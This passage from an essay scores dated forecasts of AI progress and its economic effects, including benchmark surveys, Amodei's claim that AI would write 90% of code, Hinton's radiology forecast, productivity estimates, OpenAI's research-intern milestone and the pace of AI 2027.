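| RE-Bench (open-ended machine learning problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 106% |
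| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 56% |
| Cybench (professional hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 174% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 135% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 104% |

Two of the five forecasts were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. On Cybench, some forecasters relied on how hard the test looked instead of extending earlier results. Many also thought that AI companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because doing so would attract scrutiny. On SWE-bench Verified, forecasters expected scores to rise quickly once they reached the steep part of the curve, but the rapid rise didn't happen. Epoch AI's analyst isn't sure why, since different models had together solved 87% of the problems.

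The overall forecast for FrontierMath was nearly perfect partly because errors canceled out. The median forecast was about 30% too low among people who answered before the o3 announcement and about 10% too high among those who answered afterwards. The analyst himself had thought 75% was a reasonable forecast, which he blames partly on reading too much into o3.

Some respondents also gave ranges they thought were 80% likely to contain the answer. Across the five tests, an average of 81% of the ranges did, which is excellent calibration. The OSWorld figure may predate a correction to that test's final score. Fewer than half of the respondents gave a valid range, and everyone was forecasting the same five numbers, so this is a much smaller test than hundreds of separate forecasts would be.

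The respondents did less well at forecasting how dangerous AI would become. They forecast whether OpenAI would raise the risk levels it assigns to its own models. The median forecast was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for a model's ability to act autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50% each time. A fourth question, about AI's power to persuade people, couldn't be scored because OpenAI dropped the category.

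At the start of 2025, AI Digest's respondents expected a FrontierMath score of about 40% by the end of that year. Several months later, most of the LEAP panel expected a lower score even by the end of 2026. LEAP includes economists and policy specialists, many of whom have little reason to follow mathematics tests, while people who fill in an AI forecasting survey for fun probably check the scores every month.

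### Ninety percent of whose code?

The best-known forecast that set too early a date is about programming. On 10 March 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American policy institute, that the world was not far from the point "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code". He added, "I think we'll be there in three to six months", and said that in twelve months AI "may" be writing essentially all of it. He expected programmers would still have to decide what a program should do and how to design it (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025).

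Unlike most forecasts, this one has both a number and a deadline, the latest date he gave being 10 September 2025. It was still hard to check, because Amodei said "the code" without specifying whose code he meant or what would count. When the six months were over, The Information described him as having predicted 90% of *all* code, though he hadn't said "all". Amodei told an interviewer that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at a number of companies it worked with. When asked whether this meant 90% of all code at Anthropic, he said that it was true on many teams, but not uniformly.

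*Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, assessed the forecast a little over seven months after it was made. Redwood charitably counted only Anthropic's own code and focused on merged code, meaning code that engineers have added to a shared codebase. Based partly on private conversations with Anthropic staff, it estimated that AI was writing about 50% of this code. The share was probably closer to 90% if short scripts that someone runs once and throws away also count.

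Anthropic has since reported, in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May, up from a few percent before February 2025. In its filing to go public, the company put the figure at over 90% of code contributions for September 2026. Montoro (2026), in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, points out that the filing doesn't define a contribution and that no outsider has verified the number.

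| What "the code" might mean | Was it 90% by September 2025? | Was it 90% by September 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Code by professional programmers everywhere | No | Unclear |
| Code merged at Anthropic | No, about 50% | Probably |
| All code at Anthropic, including throwaway scripts | Possibly | Almost certainly |
| Code by certain teams at Anthropic | Yes | Yes |

The second row is the fairest of the readings generous to Amodei, and on that reading he was wrong at the deadline and probably right a year later. He expected the result within six months and it took between 14 and 18, so he was off by a factor of up to three. Simon admitted to being off by a factor of four on chess. Amodei's absolute error was much smaller because his horizon was so short. Anyone who had planned around his date would have been ready a year early, compared with thirty years early for Simon's.

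Amodei gave no probability. Redwood supposes that his median was about four and a half months, which would have meant something like a 65% chance within six months. Because the forecast failed, that would give him a Brier score of 0.42. Redwood's analyst had expected the failure and thinks he would have won "a little over 1 bit" from Amodei. One bit is a factor of two, so the analyst would have given failure a probability of more than 70%, compared with Amodei's implied 35%.

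Informal claims from inside Anthropic have also been higher than the company's measurements. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, who leads work on Anthropic's programming tool, said that AI was writing "pretty much 100%" of the company's code, according to Fortune (2026). Four months later Anthropic's count was "more than 80%". Anthropic says this count is conservative because its system misses some of Claude's code, and because other software automatically generates some of the rest, so people didn't type that either. Both figures could have been given honestly, but the same forecast could resolve as true under one and false under the other.

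The share of code written by AI is an odd thing to forecast, because it can rise without people writing any less. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. If engineers had kept typing as much as before and Claude had written all the extra code, Claude's share would have been 87.5%. In fact engineers type much less now, but we couldn't have learned that from the percentage alone. A company can also help make this kind of forecast come true. Redwood notes that Anthropic's staff have reasons to use Claude as much as possible, including to learn how to get the most out of it.

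In the same talk Amodei made a much bigger forecast with a longer horizon. He said that in two, three or maybe four years (March 2027 to March 2029), AI would match Nobel Prize winners across many fields and be able to do anything a person can do on a computer. This time he gave a probability of "maybe 70 or 80 percent".

### Early errors and late errors

In October 2026, Todd compared the main groups of forecasters over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders had mostly been too optimistic, but "only a little". Todd's rule of thumb is that whatever company leaders said would happen in six months took six to 18 months.

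Amodei's forecast about code fits the rule, at least for Anthropic's own code. But Todd worked out the rule after the fact, and it is very loose. In January 2026 Amodei suggested that AI might be six to twelve months away from doing most or all of a software engineer's work. Under the rule, which allows up to three times as long, that could mean any date between July 2026 and January 2029. The rule also overstates the leaders' accuracy if we count Musk among them, because on most readings his forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 failed.

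The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has also tended to be early. Each edition ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, and the next edition grades them. Of 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025, 33 came true, 13 were partly right and 23 were wrong. That is a success rate of 48%, or 57% if a partial success counts as half.

The State of AI Report's failed predictions were mostly wrong about timing, more than direction. The 2018 report predicted that the trade war between the US and China would explicitly include access to chip companies in Taiwan and South Korea. The prediction was marked wrong in 2019, but by 2022 chips were central to American export controls. The 2023 report predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model, which also came true too late to count. The report still treats both predictions as misses, on the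 grounds that a forecast must be able to fail on timing.

Accuracy also varied by subject. In an analysis of the 59 predictions made up to 2024, those about companies and products scored 75% and those about research 63%, but hardware scored only 44%, and investment and geopolitics 38% each. Business deals and government decisions were harder to date than technology. The forecasters grade themselves, though they publish a reason for every verdict. They give no probabilities, so 48% could be a good record or a bad one. They deliberately chose unlikely events, and say they could have scored well by predicting that nothing unusual would happen.

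The form of the forecasts partly explains why bold forecasters seem to predict events too early and cautious ones too late. If someone predicts that an event will happen within a year and it happens after a week, the prediction counts as a success, even though the forecaster may have expected the event much later. The prediction counts as an error only if the event happens after the deadline or never happens. A list of such predictions, like the State of AI Report's or Amodei's, can therefore reveal only the cases where the forecaster expected events too early.

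The reverse is true of low probabilities. A forecaster who gives an event a 2% chance by some date looks foolish if it happens and gets no credit if it doesn't. So when writers pick out the worst forecasts, the cautious ones will be about events that came sooner than expected. Forecasts of a number on a fixed date can be too high or too low, and AI Digest's respondents, who made forecasts of this kind, erred in both directions.

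The bias toward early yeses affects these comparisons too. Todd wrote in October about several forecasts for the end of December. At that point he could see that some were too low, but he couldn't yet know that any were too high. The Olympiad question could likewise be settled in 2025 only because the gold medal had come early. The forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro were too low even allowing for this bias, since AI had beaten them by a huge margin with a year to go.

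### Skill, questions or a faster pace?

AI progress has sped up, which can explain why some forecasting errors were so large. METR time horizons now double faster than they used to, and Todd's halfway guesses would have been sensible if the faster trend had had an even chance of ending. But the speedup can't explain why forecasters were underestimating AI before it began, as they did in Steinhardt's contests, which were over by 2023.

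The choice of questions probably explains more. Nearly all of these forecasts concern tests that a computer can grade, because those are easy to settle, but they are also easy for AI companies to train for. Researchers tend to write a new test when models are improving on the old ones, so new tests begin with low scores and a good chance of a fast rise. Epoch AI's analyst warns that RE-Bench, for example, has clean problems with quick feedback, unlike real AI research, where people work with millions of lines of code. A record of underestimating test scores is therefore weak evidence that people are underestimating AI's progress on work that a computer can't grade.

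That leaves skill, and the evidence points more to knowledge of the subject than to general forecasting ability. Superforecasters matched the experts across the whole XPT but predicted the slowest progress of any group on AI, where their habit of starting from how rarely things change made their forecasts worse. They have since adjusted. In LEAP's spring 2026 survey, superforecasters expected slightly longer METR time horizons than experts did, and expected the eight-hour mark two years sooner.

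AI Digest's respondents who expected machines to do every task by 2030 forecast the five tests slightly worse than those who expected a later date, though the difference could easily be chance. Epoch AI points out that people can agree about next year's scores but disagree about how much those scores matter, as do Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that AGI is decades away.

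Moving every forecast of AI's abilities to an earlier date would not reliably correct these errors. It would have worked well for the XPT and for the researchers' forecast of 2054, but it would have made the SWE-bench Verified forecasts worse and Amodei's much worse. It would also fail for forecasters who have already made the correction. AI Digest's respondents did so after the o3 announcement, when their FrontierMath forecasts went from too low to too high within a few weeks.

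## How well have dated forecasts of AI's effects on work and the economy done?

Most of the forecasters who underestimated AI's abilities were right about its effect on the economy as a whole. Todd notes that he and most others expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and it has had none. Forecasts therefore need separate dates for when AI gains an ability and when that ability affects the economy.

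Before AI that can do a job replaces the people doing it, a company has to turn that ability into a product that costs less than their work. Regulators and insurers have to accept the product, users have to learn when to trust it, and employers have to reorganize around it. If all this takes seven years, a forecaster who correctly says that AI will be able to do a job in 2027, and tells everyone in that job to leave by 2028, will have told them to leave six years too soon.

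Some effects of an AI ability come before the ability itself, because people act on what they expect. Students avoid careers that they think AI will take over, and companies build data centers for customers they don't yet have. Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that demand from data centers has raised the prices of goods such as memory chips. Together with higher software prices, this was enough to push up overall US inflation, while AI's effects on jobs and productivity still looked small.

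### Slow spread or fast spread

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case that AI will spread slowly in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the building of useful applications, and adoption, which can go no faster than people and institutions change. Factories gained little from electricity until their owners redesigned buildings and production lines around it, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's large economic effects to take decades too.

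In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) give a more specific time horizon than "decades". They think growth above 10% a year is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and that 4% to 5% is a more reasonable expectation. They also think an explosion in AI's abilities is already happening, so they disagree with people at AI companies mainly about how long those abilities will take to raise growth.

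Moll and Imas list some of the forecasts they reject. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has said that AI could raise growth to 10% or 15% a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that the coming decade could see 30% or more. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advised people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s. Moll and Imas take this to mean growth of 100% a year, but the phrase doesn't specify how long each doubling would take. One doubling over the decade would need only 7% annual growth, and two would need 15%.

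The best evidence that AI is spreading fast is the number of people who already use it. Fruits and Stout (2026) report in *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* that nearly 40% of American adults under 65 were using AI tools by late 2024, a faster start than personal computers or the internet had. Liu and Webber (2026) report in *AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior* that more than half of working-age Americans had used generative AI by August 2025. One reason for the speed is that anyone with a phone can try a chatbot, while factories had to buy motors to use electricity.

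Companies have been slower to adopt AI. According to Gowder's summary of a Federal Reserve analysis, only about 18% of American firms had adopted it by the end of 2025, and Carollo and colleagues found that most firms used it lightly or not at all. Adoption figures can therefore support forecasts of either fast or slow spread. But jobs and productivity depend mostly on whether companies change how they work, and the company figures so far support the slower forecasts.

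### Hinton and the radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who later won a Nobel Prize, made one of the best-known forecasts about AI and a particular job at a conference in Toronto in 2016. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* quotes him as saying, "People should stop training radiologists now." He called it "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, then added, "It might be 10 years, but we've got plenty of radiologists already."

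The five years ended in late 2021 and the ten years in late 2026. Later accounts often merge Hinton's claims and drop the second date. Knowable Magazine, for example, writes that he predicted computers would replace radiologists within five years. Hinton predicted that deep learning would do better than radiologists, and only implied that they would lose their jobs, through his coyote comparison and his advice to stop training them. The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, also separates the prediction from the advice. He points out that Hinton was an expert on what AI could do but not on the other things that determine how many radiologists a country needs.

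Whether the claim about ability came true depends on what "better" covers. Hinton has since said he was speaking only about image analysis (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*). AI now interprets some images as well as trained radiologists, and sometimes better, according to Knowable Magazine. By early 2026 American regulators had cleared about 1,400 medical devices that use AI, roughly three-quarters of them for radiology. But clearance doesn't mean a device is better than a doctor, and most of the radiology models Gans describes look for a single problem in a single type of image. A radiologist who wanted to use AI for everything would have to switch between dozens of models.

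Hinton was right by 2026, the later of his two dates, if he meant that AI would match or beat radiologists at finding many specific problems. If he meant that AI would be better at reading the full mix of scans that arrive in a day, he was almost certainly wrong about 2021, and the evidence for 2026 is incomplete. The Decoder reports that Hinton thinks he got the direction right but the speed wrong.

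Radiologists can still be useful when an AI is more accurate than they are. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, imagines an AI that finds 95% of the nodules in lung scans while radiologists find 90%. If their mistakes were unrelated, the radiologist would catch 90% of what the AI missed, and together they would find 99.5%. Real teams may do worse, because people can trust a machine too much. In one study, even experienced radiologists read mammograms much less accurately when an AI had given them a wrong answer.

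The implied forecast about jobs failed by either date. The number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% in ten years. The Mayo Clinic, a large hospital group, employed 55% more radiologists at its Minnesota base in 2025 than in 2016, according to Radiology Business. In May 2026 there were 7,469 open job postings, 1,470 of which had been open for more than 60 days. The average salary reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year. Some other evidence that people cite is about a different job. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, reports that the San Francisco Bay Area is short of about 600 technologists, who take the scans that radiologists read.

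The forecast failed partly because reading scans is only one part of the job. Gans cites an estimate that diagnosis takes about a third of a radiologist's time. The rest goes to tasks such as supervising scans, advising other doctors and teaching. If AI had taken over all the diagnosis and nothing else had changed, hospitals would have needed two-thirds as many radiologists. But caseloads grew by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, so hospitals would have needed about 83% as many radiologists as before. That would have been a serious loss of jobs, but far from the end of the profession. Cheaper scans would probably have raised demand further.

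Rules and insurance also kept AI from taking over diagnosis. Medicare and Medicaid, the American public health programs, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final read. A company that retrains an approved model has to get it approved again. Insurers are reluctant to cover diagnosis by AI alone, because one faulty model could harm far more patients than one careless doctor. An expert on neural networks could easily have overlooked this in 2016.

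The advice to stop training radiologists was worse than either forecast, because it was sound only if both were right, and following it meant acting before anyone could know whether they were. Radiology residencies last five or six years. American programs offered a record 1,208 places in 2025, 4% more than the year before. If programs had stopped admitting residents in 2017, the country would now be missing four or five years of graduates, probably more than 4,000 radiologists, on top of the existing shortage.

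The advice looks different for people who were further from qualifying. A doctor who wrote about the forecast for The New Republic was in the third year of college when Hinton spoke and in the second year of residency eight years later. For someone at that stage, the choice depended on the job market from about 2028 onward, which nobody can judge yet. The doctor knew at least a few people who had chosen other careers because of predictions like Hinton's. Employment projections suggest that they gave up a career that would have been safe for at least the near future. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects radiology jobs to grow 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations, according to CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study*.

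Gans compares radiologists to the canary in a coal mine and argues that, since AI hasn't displaced them, we should be more confident that it won't displace people elsewhere. That is probably too reassuring. Few other jobs have a law that requires a licensed human to finish the work, or demand that grows by a quarter in seven years. The evidence from radiology also runs only to 2026 and covers only the AI of the past ten years.

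### Revenue, worry and work tasks

Some forecasts of AI's effects give a number and a date, so we can score them properly. The AI Digest survey, whose respondents forecast test scores for the end of 2025 so well, also asked about public concern and AI companies' revenue. The LEAP panel forecast the share of work tasks people would do with AI's help. In the table, "annualized" revenue is roughly the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve.

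| What people forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
| Share of Americans who call computers or technology the country's most important problem, end of 2025 | 2% | about 0.6% |
| Share of work tasks assisted by AI, end of 2025 | 4% | 5.7% |

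The forecasters underestimated 2025 revenue by nearly half. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion based on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI later put the true figure for the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied that revenue would grow 3.4 times, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting figure. If forecasters were predicting a growth multiple, the outdated figure explains about 40% of the error. The rest came from underestimating growth, since revenue grew 4.8 times in a year.

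Even the people with the most aggressive views underestimated revenue. *AI 2027* put the largest AI company's revenue at $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. Todd's median forecast for the leading companies at the end of 2026 was $225 billion, which he thinks may be too high. Neither his forecast nor the superforecasters' $90 billion can be scored until 31 December, but revenue would have to fall for theirs to be right.

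Forecasters overestimated how much public concern about technology would grow. In 2024, about 0.45% of Americans named computers or technology as the country's biggest problem. Forecasters expected that share to more than quadruple in a year, but it rose by about two-fifths. A few forecast more than 5%, some because they wrongly expected AI to disrupt the job market. The question was also a poor measure of worry, since someone can be frightened of AI and still think that prices or politics are a bigger problem.

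The forecast for work tasks was too low, but 5.7% is still a small share. If those tasks took up 5.7% of working time and AI cut the time they take by a quarter, it would save 1.4% of working time. This is one way AI companies' revenue can quintuple in a year while the rest of the economy hardly changes.

### A productivity forecast for 2034

The economist Daron Acemoglu used similar arithmetic for a ten-year forecast. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, released in 2024, he estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. Total factor productivity is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labor and capital. His estimate is the product of four numbers. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put different numbers into the same formula that year and got a result ten times as large, as MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*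 shows:

| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP from tasks that AI could affect | 20% | 60% |
| Share of those tasks that are profitable to automate | 23% | 50% |
| Average cost saving on them | 27% | 40% |
| Labor's share of the value produced | 53.5% | 57% |
| Productivity gain over ten years (all four multiplied) | 0.66% | 6.8% |

Each pair of inputs differs by at most a factor of three, but the differences multiply. The second row reflects most of the delay between ability and effect, because AI may be able to do a task years before the task is worth automating. Acemoglu thought even 0.66% might be too high, because early studies of AI's benefits looked at tasks that are easy to learn.

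Even economists who expect AI to spread slowly can disagree by a factor of ten about how much it will add to GDP. Acemoglu expects it to add 1.1% to 1.6% in total over the decade, according to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* Moll and Imas consider annual growth of 4% or 5% reasonable, compared with an American average of about 3% since 1947. Ten years at that rate would leave the economy 10% to 20% larger than it would be at 3% growth.

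Official statistics can't yet show whether Acemoglu's forecast is right. Output per hour rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, close to the average of about 2% since 1947. It grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter (Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026*), but at an average of only about 1.6% over the three quarters before. Acemoglu's forecast amounts to less than a tenth of a percentage point a year, far too little to detect in figures that vary this much. Output per hour also rises when companies buy more equipment, and Carollo and colleagues think the recent improvement in productivity mostly began before generative AI spread.

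The inputs to Acemoglu's forecast are easier to check than the result. His first two numbers imply that it will be profitable for AI to take over tasks worth 4.6% of GDP within ten years. By the end of 2025, AI was already assisting with 5.7% of work tasks. The two figures don't measure the same thing, because assistance may save very little, but they suggest that his estimate of how far AI will spread is too low. Todd expects AI to assist with 12% of work tasks by 2027. If it saved 27% on each, the formula would give a gain of about 1.7%, more than double Acemoglu's limit, with seven years of the forecast period left.

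If, by 2034, productivity growth has been at least half a percentage point above normal for several years, and the industries that use AI most have seen the largest gains, that would be strong evidence against his forecast. Ordinary growth together with small measured savings would support it. Ordinary growth alone would be weaker support, since AI might have offset a slowdown that had some other cause.

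### Half of entry-level office jobs

In May 2025, Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% in one to five years, meaning between May 2026 and May 2030. Chicago Booth Review and Quiroz-Gutierrez both leave out the early date and give only "within five years". Retellings of Hinton's forecast usually leave out its late date.

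Nothing like this had happened by the early date, and it still hasn't. Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that the unemployment rate was 4.0% in November 2026. But employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. Unemployment fell only because people left the labor force, which has shrunk by a million in a year. The unemployment rate doesn't count people who have stopped looking for work, so it could understate the damage.

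People leaving the labor force can't have lowered the unemployment rate much. The American labor force is about 170 million people, so if all of the million who left had stayed and failed to find work, the rate would be about 4.6%. Many of them probably left for reasons unrelated to AI, such as retirement. One economist whom Rainey quotes called the report "awesomely strong", arguing that employers are running out of people to hire.

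The overall rate is a poor measure of the first half of the warning, because beginners in office jobs are a small part of the workforce. Carollo and colleagues, who did most of their analysis in June 2026, see some effect on people early in their careers and on a few narrow occupations, and think most of the change is still to come. Leland Crane and Paul Soto, in a paper listed by the San Francisco Fed, find that employment growth among programmers has slowed sharply since language models appeared, though a steep rise in interest rates in 2022 also hurt technology companies. A review from Brookings calls the evidence on AI and jobs inconclusive and says that claims of harm to particular groups are premature. None of these findings is close to a loss of half the jobs.

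The warning has not yet been refuted. Only about an eighth of the period between the two dates has passed, and unemployment can rise quickly. In the recession that began at the end of 2007, it rose from 5% to 10% in less than two years. To reach 10% by May 2030, unemployment would have to rise by six points in three and a half years.

Economists at Amodei's company treat an outcome like this as the extreme case. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) model three scenarios to 2030 for the Anthropic Institute. In the modest scenario, AI raises unemployment by 0.1 percentage points. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, and the economy grows by 15% a year. They also surveyed American adults, whose median answers implied a 4% fall in cognitive employment. Amodei has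 more recently argued that AI may transform and expand some kinds of work as well as replace them.

The extreme scenario suggests a way to judge the warning in 2030. A recession could push unemployment above 10% without AI, but output would then be falling. If AI were the cause, output should be growing quickly and the job losses should be concentrated in office work. To judge the other half of the warning, about entry-level jobs, someone would have to decide now which jobs count as entry-level and how many there were in May 2025. The measure should be the number of people in these jobs, not the number of layoffs, because companies can also eliminate jobs by not hiring the next class of graduates.

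If unemployment is still near 4% in May 2030 and companies employ about as many junior office workers as they did in 2025, the outcome Amodei warned about will not have happened. But nobody will be able to give his forecast a Brier score, because he said that AI "could" cause it and never gave a probability.

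## Can a long-dated forecast be judged before its date arrives?

Amodei's warning about office jobs runs until May 2030, and other AI forecasts run for decades. People who have to act before those dates can't wait for a Brier score, so they need indirect evidence. They can check whether early signs of the event have appeared, compare progress with the pace the forecast predicted, look up the forecaster's record on shorter-term questions, or find out what other forecasters and traders expect.

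### Working backward from March 2027

In March 2025, Anthropic told the White House's science policy office that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Such an AI would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, and its developer could run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed.

Ryan Greenblatt made this prediction precise in a November 2025 post for Redwood Research. He took it to mean that AI could do nearly all of three kinds of work without human help: AI research, remote scientific work at any given company in most fields, and office jobs that people can do remotely. He would call the prediction false if AI obviously couldn't do these things by the start of July 2027.

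Greenblatt also had to guess the probability, because Anthropic's wording varied. Anthropic wrote "we expect" in a blog post, but only that such systems "could emerge" by then in its formal submission. He assumed Anthropic meant about 50%, and put his own probability at about 6%. The 50% may be unfair to Amodei, who said in the same month that AI would reach roughly this level in two to four years, or March 2027 at the earliest.

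To judge Anthropic's forecast before July 2027, Greenblatt worked out what the world should look like in the meantime if it was right. He compressed the sequence of events in *AI 2027* to 60% of its length, so that powerful AI would arrive at the start of March 2027.

| Date | Sign that Anthropic was right | Has it appeared? |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Research engineers work 1.8 times as fast with AI, which usually succeeds at day-long tasks | Nearly, and on time |
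| June 2026 | Almost 3 times as fast, and two-week tasks | Disputed |
| September 2026 | About 5 times as fast, and tasks of many months | Disputed |
| October or November 2026 | Huge software projects that are easy to check | Yes, about six months early |
| December 2026 | AI does all research engineering | Not publicly, as of 5 December |

The best evidence on the first sign is Greenblatt's own estimate for the start of April, in Redwood Research's *My picture of the present in AI* (2026). He thought AI was making engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.6 times as fast, and that Anthropic's best model matched its engineers on tasks that take them about five hours. Those engineers already know the code. The original sign assumed an engineer who didn't and would therefore be slower, so the gap between five hours and a full day may be smaller than it looks. Greenblatt had expected AI to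 reach this level in December.

AI became able to do huge software projects earlier than expected. By April, according to Greenblatt's *AI can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (Redwood Research, 2026), Claude had written a compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions) almost entirely by itself. In Greenblatt's tests, AI did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on large software projects. Its errors rarely matter much on such projects because it can keep testing its work and fixing its mistakes. Greenblatt raised his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. He didn't raise it further because most AI research needs expensive experiments or good judgment, which AI can't easily check.

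The signs for June and September are hard to judge because nobody has a good measure of how much AI speeds up engineers. In August, Lifland and colleagues listed widely differing estimates. Anthropic's staff had put the coding speed-up at about 4 times in an April survey. A METR study had found between 1.04 and 1.2 times, which METR considers too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Kokotajlo's estimate was 2 times. The June speed-up came early by the staff's estimate but was already late by Kokotajlo's.

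In November, METR's findings at Anthropic implied that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Greenblatt had calculated in 2025 that even engineers working 10 times as fast might make AI progress only about 1.7 times as fast. If both figures are right, either Anthropic's engineers are well past the September sign or AI now helps with much more than engineering.

A forecast may remain unlikely even after a clear sign in its favor. Suppose a sign has a 60% chance of appearing if Anthropic is right that powerful AI will arrive by early 2027, and a 10% chance if it is wrong. Someone who starts at Greenblatt's 6% shouldLift their probability to about 28% if the sign appears and lower it to about 3% if it doesn't. Greenblatt planned a smaller increase, to perhaps 15%, if everything in the timeline happened through June.

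The method's main weakness here is that Greenblatt, not Anthropic, devised the signs. He assumed fairly smooth progress, so if the signs don't appear, Anthropic could reply that it had expected a late breakthrough. The only earlier sign the company had offered was Amodei's forecast of the share of code AI would write. Greenblatt thinks this is a poor measure, because Anthropic's staff reported a speed-up of only 20% to 40% when AI was probably writing most of the code they kept.

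### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI announced an early milestone of its own in an October 2025 livestream. Its head, Sam Altman, said "we think it is plausible" that the company would have an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called these dates internal goals and warned that they might be quite wrong. The Information called his statement a "very specific prediction". Of a plausible outcome, a goal and a prediction, only the prediction clearly fails if the date passes without the milestone being met.

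On 6 September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had, by its own measurements, reached the intern goal. OpenAI defines an intern as an AI that can do clearly specified research under human direction, including work that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Three weeks later, Altman told developers, "We now have an AI research intern" (Constantin, 2026).

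Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objected that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the grade. The evidence also supports the announcement only indirectly. OpenAI reported that its AI agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labor. This figure measures how long the agents ran, though Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described it as three days of research *output*. Eight hours spent on a useless experiment would count as a full workday. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, also cautioned against reading the figure as three extra researchers.

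OpenAI's figures on success are more useful. Its agents had become better at the tasks researchers gave them, but over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. The definition allows for human direction, but a person who has to step in during an afternoon's task might have to step in many times during a task of several days. OpenAI probably has an "intern" on a generous reading of the definition, but nobody outside the company can settle whether it has one on a strict reading.

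Anthropic has let outsiders check a similar kind of claim. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that its July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic has said that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, which requires progress to be twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, read METR's evidence as showing that the company had probably met it. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the investigation. Outside access gives people a reason to trust a grade they can't check themselves, even though it doesn't end the arguments.

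The intern's arrival on time is weak evidence for the March 2028 date. OpenAI says it is making "strong progress" toward an automated researcher, which Kahn describes as a system that could set its own research questions. In August, high-level planning was still a minimal share of the work OpenAI's agents did, so the intern milestone barely tested the ability a researcher would add. Someone who expected the researcher in 2027 would also have expected an intern by September 2026, so the milestone can't show that 2028 is a better forecast than an earlier date.

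### How fast is *AI 2027* coming true?

A detailed scenario gives readers more to check than one or two milestones. The AI Futures Project grades *AI 2027* with a pace multiplier, the ratio of actual to predicted speed. A multiplier of 1 means events are on schedule, and 0.5 means they are taking twice as long. For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. *AI 2027* predicted that the leading company would be worth $500 billion in June, but OpenAI didn't reach that value until October. The increase took about six months instead of two, so the multiplier is about a third.

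Using many such comparisons, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), published in February, found that progress was running at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. In August, Lifland and colleagues put it at 70% to 90%. To turn a multiplier *m* into a new date, divide the predicted waiting time by it:

new date = start + (predicted date − start) / *m*

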